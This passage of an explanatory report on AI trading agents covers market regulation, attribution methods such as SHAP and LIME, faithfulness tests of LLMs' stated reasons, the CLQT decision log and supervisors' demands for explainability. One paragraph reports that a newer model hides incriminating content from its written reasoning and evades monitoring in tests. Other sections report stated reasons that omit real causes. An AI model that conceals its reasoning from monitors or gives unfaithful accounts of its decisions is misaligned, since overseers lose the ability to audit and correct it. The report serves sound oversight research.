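|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on algorithmic trading, and its UK version | Investment firms | Have test methods before deployment, run yearly stress tests, and be able to block and cancel orders | Very probably, if an investment firm runs it |
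| ESMA's briefing | National supervisors | Check that firms' order controls work and that firms consider the effects of AI | Yes, but it is non-binding |
| US market access rule | Brokers | Block orders above preset credit or capital limits | It covers the agent's orders, not its decisions |
| US bank model guidance | Mainly large banks | Follow principles for testing and monitoring, without enforceable standards | No |
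| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness | No, but it will cover credit scoring |

People who build agents for their own accounts mostly fall outside these duties. The hydrologist who built a trading platform in six days is not an investment firm, so he is not required to run a stress test. If his agent traded shares through a US broker, the broker's limits would be the main regulatory control on its orders.

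A firm can also comply with every trading rule and still contribute to a crash. If agents at 400 firms each sold 300 shares at $100 because of the same false headline, each firm's records would show one ordinary $30,000 order, which would pass most limits on order size. This could happen even if every firm's systems could handle twice their usual traffic and every kill switch worked perfectly.

Supervisors could look for this weakness before it caused a crash. They could give each firm the same set of unconfirmed headlines and ask how often its agent sells and how much of its position it sells. Wang and Saxena measured this with a few hundred calls to each model. The answers would show which firms' agents are likely to sell together, which no firm can learn by testing only its own agent.

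## Do an agent's explanations hold up in unfamiliar conditions?

When an agent loses money unexpectedly, its owner and its supervisor want to know why it acted that way. Current explanations only partly answer that question, and researchers have rarely tested them in market conditions unlike the training data. Common attribution methods can mislead because they test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur together. An LLM's written reasons give some information about its decisions but omit important factors. A full record of what the agent read, proposed and traded is more reliable, although it is more useful for locating an error than for explaining it.

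### Three kinds of explanation

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why an agent acted as it did. Suppose an LLM agent sells 2,000 shares at $45 after a company reports earnings of $1.10 a share. The data feed gives the analysts' forecast as $1.20, but that is last year's figure, and the real forecast was $1.05. The price soon rises to $50, so the sale cost the agent $10,000. Its developer could offer three things as an explanation:

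| Explanation | In this case | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, which divides a decision among its inputs | The gap between earnings and forecast accounts for most of the sale | Which inputs the model responded to | That the forecast was wrong |
| The LLM's written reasons | The company missed forecasts | How the LLM justified the sale | Whether that reason caused the sale |
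| A record of what the agent read and did | The feed supplied $1.20, and the agent checked no second source | Where the error entered | Why the LLM reacted so strongly to the figure |

A reinforcement learning policy writes no reasons, so its developer has only attribution and the record.

### Shapley values for two inputs

One widely used form of attribution uses Shapley values, from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to a decision, over every order in which the inputs could change from a reference case to the actual one. SHAP is a software method for estimating these values. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, cite a survey in which SHAP was among the methods that UK financial firms used most.

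In this hypothetical example, two policies decide how much of a portfolio to hold in stocks. Their only inputs are the VIX and the market's volatility over the last 60 days:

| VIX | Recent volatility | Policy A holds | Policy B holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 45 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 15 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 45 | 50% | 10% | 10% |

On a crisis day, when the VIX and recent volatility are both high, policy A's holding is 10%, compared with 60% on an ordinary day. If the VIX rises first, it lowers the holding by 10 points, from 60% to 50%. If it rises second, it lowers the holding by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. The VIX's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −20 points. The same calculation gives −30 points for recent volatility, and the two values add up to the total change of −50 points.

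For policy B, the values are −45 for the VIX and −5 for recent volatility. But if the two inputs were always low together or high together in the training data, the policies would have made identical trades on every day in the record. Their attributions would differ only because of the two middle rows, which describe conditions absent from that data.

A developer could avoid impossible inputs by averaging over realistic combinations only. In this market, a VIX of 45 always came with volatility of 50%, so either input reveals the other, and each gets −25 points under both policies. This method therefore hides the difference between the policies. It would also give recent volatility −25 points even if a policy ignored that input completely.

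The difference between policies A and B matters on the first morning of a shock, when the VIX has jumped to 45 but 60-day volatility is still 10%. Policy A keeps 50% in stocks, while policy B keeps 20%. The developer can find this out by testing each policy on that exact combination, which is more useful than an average over conditions that include it.

LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on slightly altered versions of an input. It has the same weakness: *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that both methods use inputs that need not resemble real data, and cites researchers who exploited this to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. In the paper's own experiment, on census data, changing how one numerical feature was coded changed LIME's attributions. The usual measure of how well LIME's simple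 model fits stayed almost constant, so checking it would not have revealed the change.

### Unstable explanations in credit scoring

Most financial studies of whether explanations stay stable concern credit models. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) added random noise to datasets, including one on home-equity loans, and compared explanations from before and after the models were retrained. On a health dataset, SHAP explanations were much more stable when training penalised large weights more strongly, so stability depends partly on the developer's choices.

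*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes an index of explanation stability, on which higher scores are better. The table gives its scores for LIME explanations of four models built from decision trees:

| Model | German loan applicants | Telecom customers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CatBoost | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LightGBM | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The four models were almost equally stable on the telecom data but differed widely in stability on the loan data. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, which is a problem for anyone relying on the score after a distribution shift.

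Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently. The top feature under LIME, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) report in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that LIME can give different explanations when run again under the same conditions.

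None of these studies covers a trading agent in a crash. Unrealistic combinations of inputs may well be a worse problem there, because a policy that takes 60 daily returns and several measures of volatility has many inputs that move together.

### Testing an LLM's reasons on 100 decisions

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what caused the decision, and a convincing explanation is not evidence of it. TraderBench, for example, credits an agent for the reasons it gives for its options trades, but a judge who reads those reasons can tell only whether they are sensible.

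A better test changes the fact that the agent called decisive and checks whether its behaviour follows, as *Position* (2026) describes in general terms. Suppose an agent sold in 100 cases and each time gave an earnings miss as the reason. The tester turns each miss into a beat, leaves everything else alone and runs the agent again. The tester also reruns the original prompts, to measure random variation, and separately replaces the company's name, which the agent never gave as a reason:

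| Change to the prompt | Decisions that change | Decisions that depended on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 | – |
| The earnings miss becomes a beat | 64 of 100 | About 60 |
| Another company's name | 28 of 100 | About 20 |

The last column corrects for random variation. If a share f of decisions depends on the fact and always changes, and a tenth of the others change by chance, the total share that changes is f + 0.1(1 − f). Setting this equal to 0.64 gives f = 0.6. So the stated reason was a real cause in about 60 cases, and the name influenced about 20, although the agent never mentioned it. With 100 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the observed 64% runs from about 54% to 73%.

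In the other 40 cases, the reason the agent gave may still have been a real one. If the share price had also fallen below a level at which the agent always sells, either fact alone would have been enough to make it sell, so reversing only one would not change the decision. The tester can check for this by reversing both facts at once.

Changing one input while holding the others fixed can create unusual combinations, a difficulty shared by Shapley values. For example, a prompt might report excellent earnings alongside a 9% price fall, and the agent's response may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary cases. If the tester changes the price as well, they cannot tell which change mattered. Running both versions is the best compromise.

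Under prediction consistency, a high share of unchanged predictions counts as a sign of memorisation, even if the altered facts were irrelevant. This test avoids that problem because it alters a fact that the agent itself called decisive. But results from calm markets apply only to those conditions, so the tester should repeat the test in the invented crises that the agent already has to pass.

### Experiments on LLMs' reasons

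*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), the most direct recent experiment on what LLMs leave out of their explanations, studied safety decisions rather than financial ones. It edited the facts in each case and compared the models' decisions with their stated reasons. When a model's stated reason was expected value, its decision changed in the predicted direction in 59% of cases for o3, 73% for Sonnet 4.6, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Opus 4.8. The stated reasons omitted some factors that changed decisions and stressed others that had little effect. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in at least 92% of its reasons but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Those reasons are not necessarily unfaithful, since a higher probability may be relevant without being high enough to change the decision.

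Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an LLM agent had to work out which log files were locked before moving them. In one test with a small model, the agent moved a given file in 37 cases when it was unlocked and in four when it was locked. After the researchers inserted reasoning written for the opposite situation, the agent moved the file in four cases when it was unlocked and in 39 when it was locked. The action followed the text even when the text was wrong, so written reasoning can drive a decision.

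*Project Ariadne* (2026) contradicts one step of an agent's reasoning, lets the agent redo the later steps and compares the new answer with the original. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the reasoning support the answer and that changing the reasoning affect the answer. If a trading agent cites "missed forecasts" as a reason to sell, a tester could change the phrase to "beat forecasts" in the reasoning while leaving the data alone. If the agent still sells, the written reasoning probably had little effect on the sale.

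Evidence from trading is mostly indirect. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) counted words about buying and selling in the plans of LLM traders and found that the plans strongly predicted their orders. This shows that the agents usually do what they announce, but a plan to buy can predict a purchase even if its stated reasons are invented. *LiveTradeBench* used a second LLM to label whether each explanation referred to holdings, past prices or news. These labels also record only what an agent mentions, not what influenced its decisions. The same study found that delaying the agents' decisions lowered their returns, which is better evidence that they used current information.

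*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared LLMs' explanations of their own predictions with SHAP values on financial data. When the explanations and SHAP values disagree, either could be wrong, because SHAP has weaknesses too. In the second study, the three small models predicted bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiry poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, so even a faithful explanation of their predictions would be of little use.

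Asking an agent to explain a decision can change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models' risky choices more rational by the standard of economic theory, while asking for a long mathematical one often made them less rational than the short one did. An agent that explains itself during testing but not when trading may therefore make different decisions from the ones tested. Written reasoning also doesn't reliably improve trading. *The Price of Thought* (2026) cites a study of an LLM trading an S&P 500 fund, where adding written reasoning brought no overall improvement in performance.

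A newer model's reasoning can also be less informative than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they do not show that a trading agent would hide its motives. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. A firm that switches models should at least repeat its faithfulness tests.

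### CLQT: a record of every stage

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) divides each trading decision into five stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a portfolio, placing orders and reviewing the result. For every decision, the software stores the data the agent received, its analysis, the trades it proposed, the trades that remained after portfolio limits were applied, the orders and their costs, and each tool call.

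Each record also contains a hash, a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous record. If someone alters one record, the codes no longer match. Qu and Chen acknowledge that a person who controls the whole store could still replace every record and recompute the codes. A firm could prevent this by sending each day's code to an outside party.

The paper appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added a live test. In the backtest, five models made a decision every two weeks from June 2025 to June 2026. The live test ran six newer models in simulated accounts for 18 trading days, ending on 10 July 2026. Each model ran both as a committee of specialised agents and as a single agent with access to every tool.

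In the live test, two of the single agents often left their portfolios unchanged, Gemini 3.5 Flash on nine days and MiniMax-M3 on eight. According to the records, Gemini had worked out a complete investment case but used up its allowance of tool calls before submitting it, while MiniMax had submitted an answer in an invalid format. In both cases the software kept the old portfolio, which would look like a decision to hold to anyone who saw only the returns.

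Qu and Chen then changed the software to handle both faults. The two agents had failed to trade on 17 of their combined 24 days before the change, and they traded on all 12 days after it. The test had no control group, but the difference is large and fits the diagnosis. In a crisis, the same faults could leave an agent holding a falling portfolio even though it had written that it should sell.

In the backtest, Qwen3-235B running as a committee had by far the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, but it completed only five of 26 decisions.

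### Do the trades follow from the analysis?

CLQT's best-known finding is that agents' portfolios do not follow from their own analysis. It rests on two scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | Backtest | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed trades go in the direction of the market signals | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| An LLM judge finds that the portfolio follows from the stated analysis | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.23 |

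The difference is hard to interpret because a coin toss would score about 0.5 on the first measure, while a good score on the second requires specific weights that make sense. Qu and Chen caution that the difference is not a calibrated effect size. The first measure also doesn't use the agent's stated analysis. The real evidence is the judge's low score, equivalent to 2.1 out of 5 in the backtest.

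Some of the judge's examples are clear failures. One agent recommended reducing Tesla in its analysis, but Tesla's weight in the portfolio rose by 1.7 percentage points. In other cases the LLM may not be to blame, because the judge scored the portfolio after an optimiser and the limits had changed it. For example, if an agent proposes to favour one share and the optimiser gives every share about 7%, the final portfolio contradicts the agent's analysis. Because the record stores both the proposed and the final trades, an auditor can tell whether a mismatch came from the LLM or from the later adjustments.

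The judge is moderately reliable. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with those of a second LLM judge. On 50 decisions, they had a correlation of 0.60 with the scores of a human rater, who was one of the paper's authors.

The proposed trades also show how much an agent depends on its limits. Qu and Chen removed the news, the memory and most of the analysis tools from one agent. It did about half as much analysis and proposed larger trades than any other version, but the limits reduced them. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.52, compared with 2.26 for the full agent, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Someone who looked only at returns would probably think the analysis was unnecessary.

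The test does not justify that conclusion, because the S&P 500 fund rose by 27% over the year and only four or five of the 26 decisions were made in more stressful periods. The test shows that limits can contain the damage from weak decisions in a rising market, but it does not show whether the full analysis would help in a crash.

### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain AI models used for critical activities. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, reviewed the guidance on models in five jurisdictions. Few of the texts mention explainability, but most imply it by requiring firms to document a model's logic and assumptions, have independent staff validate it, and make sure that senior managers understand it well enough to challenge it. US regulators have since replaced one of the texts, their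 2011 guidance, with a version that excludes AI agents.

Regulators differ on how well a firm must understand a model it buys from outside. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Read literally, the UAE standard would rule out any agent built on a commercial LLM.

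Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, made explainability a key point in its AI guidance of December 2024, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*. Where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors, FINMA looked more closely at what drove the application and at how it behaved under different conditions, which is the more useful of the two checks for unfamiliar markets.

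The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives the clearest instruction about unfamiliar conditions. In its 2025 guidance, it asks insurers to ensure that an AI system can fail safely, or pass the decision to a person, when the system cannot provide enough confidence under new or unexpected conditions. Neither safeguard requires anyone to explain the system's reasoning first.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that the available methods can produce explanations that are inaccurate, unstable, misleading or valid only for the cases studied, and that there is no accepted measure for checking them. They also warn that an LLM's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

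As a compromise, they propose that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The firm would have to add safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. They also suggest comparing the model with simpler ones on substantially different inputs, which for a trading agent could mean the invented crises described in earlier sections. The proposal is not binding, and it was written with banks' and insurers' models in mind.

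### How much weight should explanations carry?

The argument for explanations is that a firm cannot test every condition and needs some way to predict an agent's behaviour in the rest. Policies A and B would do equally well in a replay of any past crisis but behave differently on the first morning of a shock, and a firm could learn this only by knowing how each one uses the VIX. Lee's supply-chain study provides some support, since a model's reliance on its most important input predicted how badly a shift would damage it, though in only eight tasks. A supervisor also has to hold someone accountable for a loss, which is difficult if nobody can say how it happened.

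One argument for relying on tested behaviour and hard limits instead is that a cap on losses or positions works whether or not anyone understands the model. A plausible explanation may even do harm if it persuades a manager to raise the cap. An agent's reason can also be bad even when the agent reports it faithfully. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to proceed with an investment, refer it to compliance staff or decline. It proceeded, and its only stated reason was a claim of scarcity that the seller had made up. In other cases, agents cited genuine evidence correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many of these decisions would pass a test of faithfulness.

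The disagreement is largely about whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do in conditions it has not met, which researchers can measure. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a second LLM a model's answer and explanation and asks it to predict the model's answer to a changed question. For a trading agent, researchers could collect explanations from ordinary days and ask readers to predict the agent's decisions in invented crises. If readers predict 60 of 100 decisions correctly without the explanations and 75 with them, the explanations are informative about crises, but if the figure stays near 60, the explanations are uninformative even if they sound sensible.

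Until someone reports such a result for trading agents, the amount of money an agent controls should depend on its tested behaviour and on hard limits. Explanations are still useful for choosing the next test. If attribution suggests that a policy relies mainly on the VIX, the developer should test how the policy behaves when the VIX feed freezes at yesterday's value.
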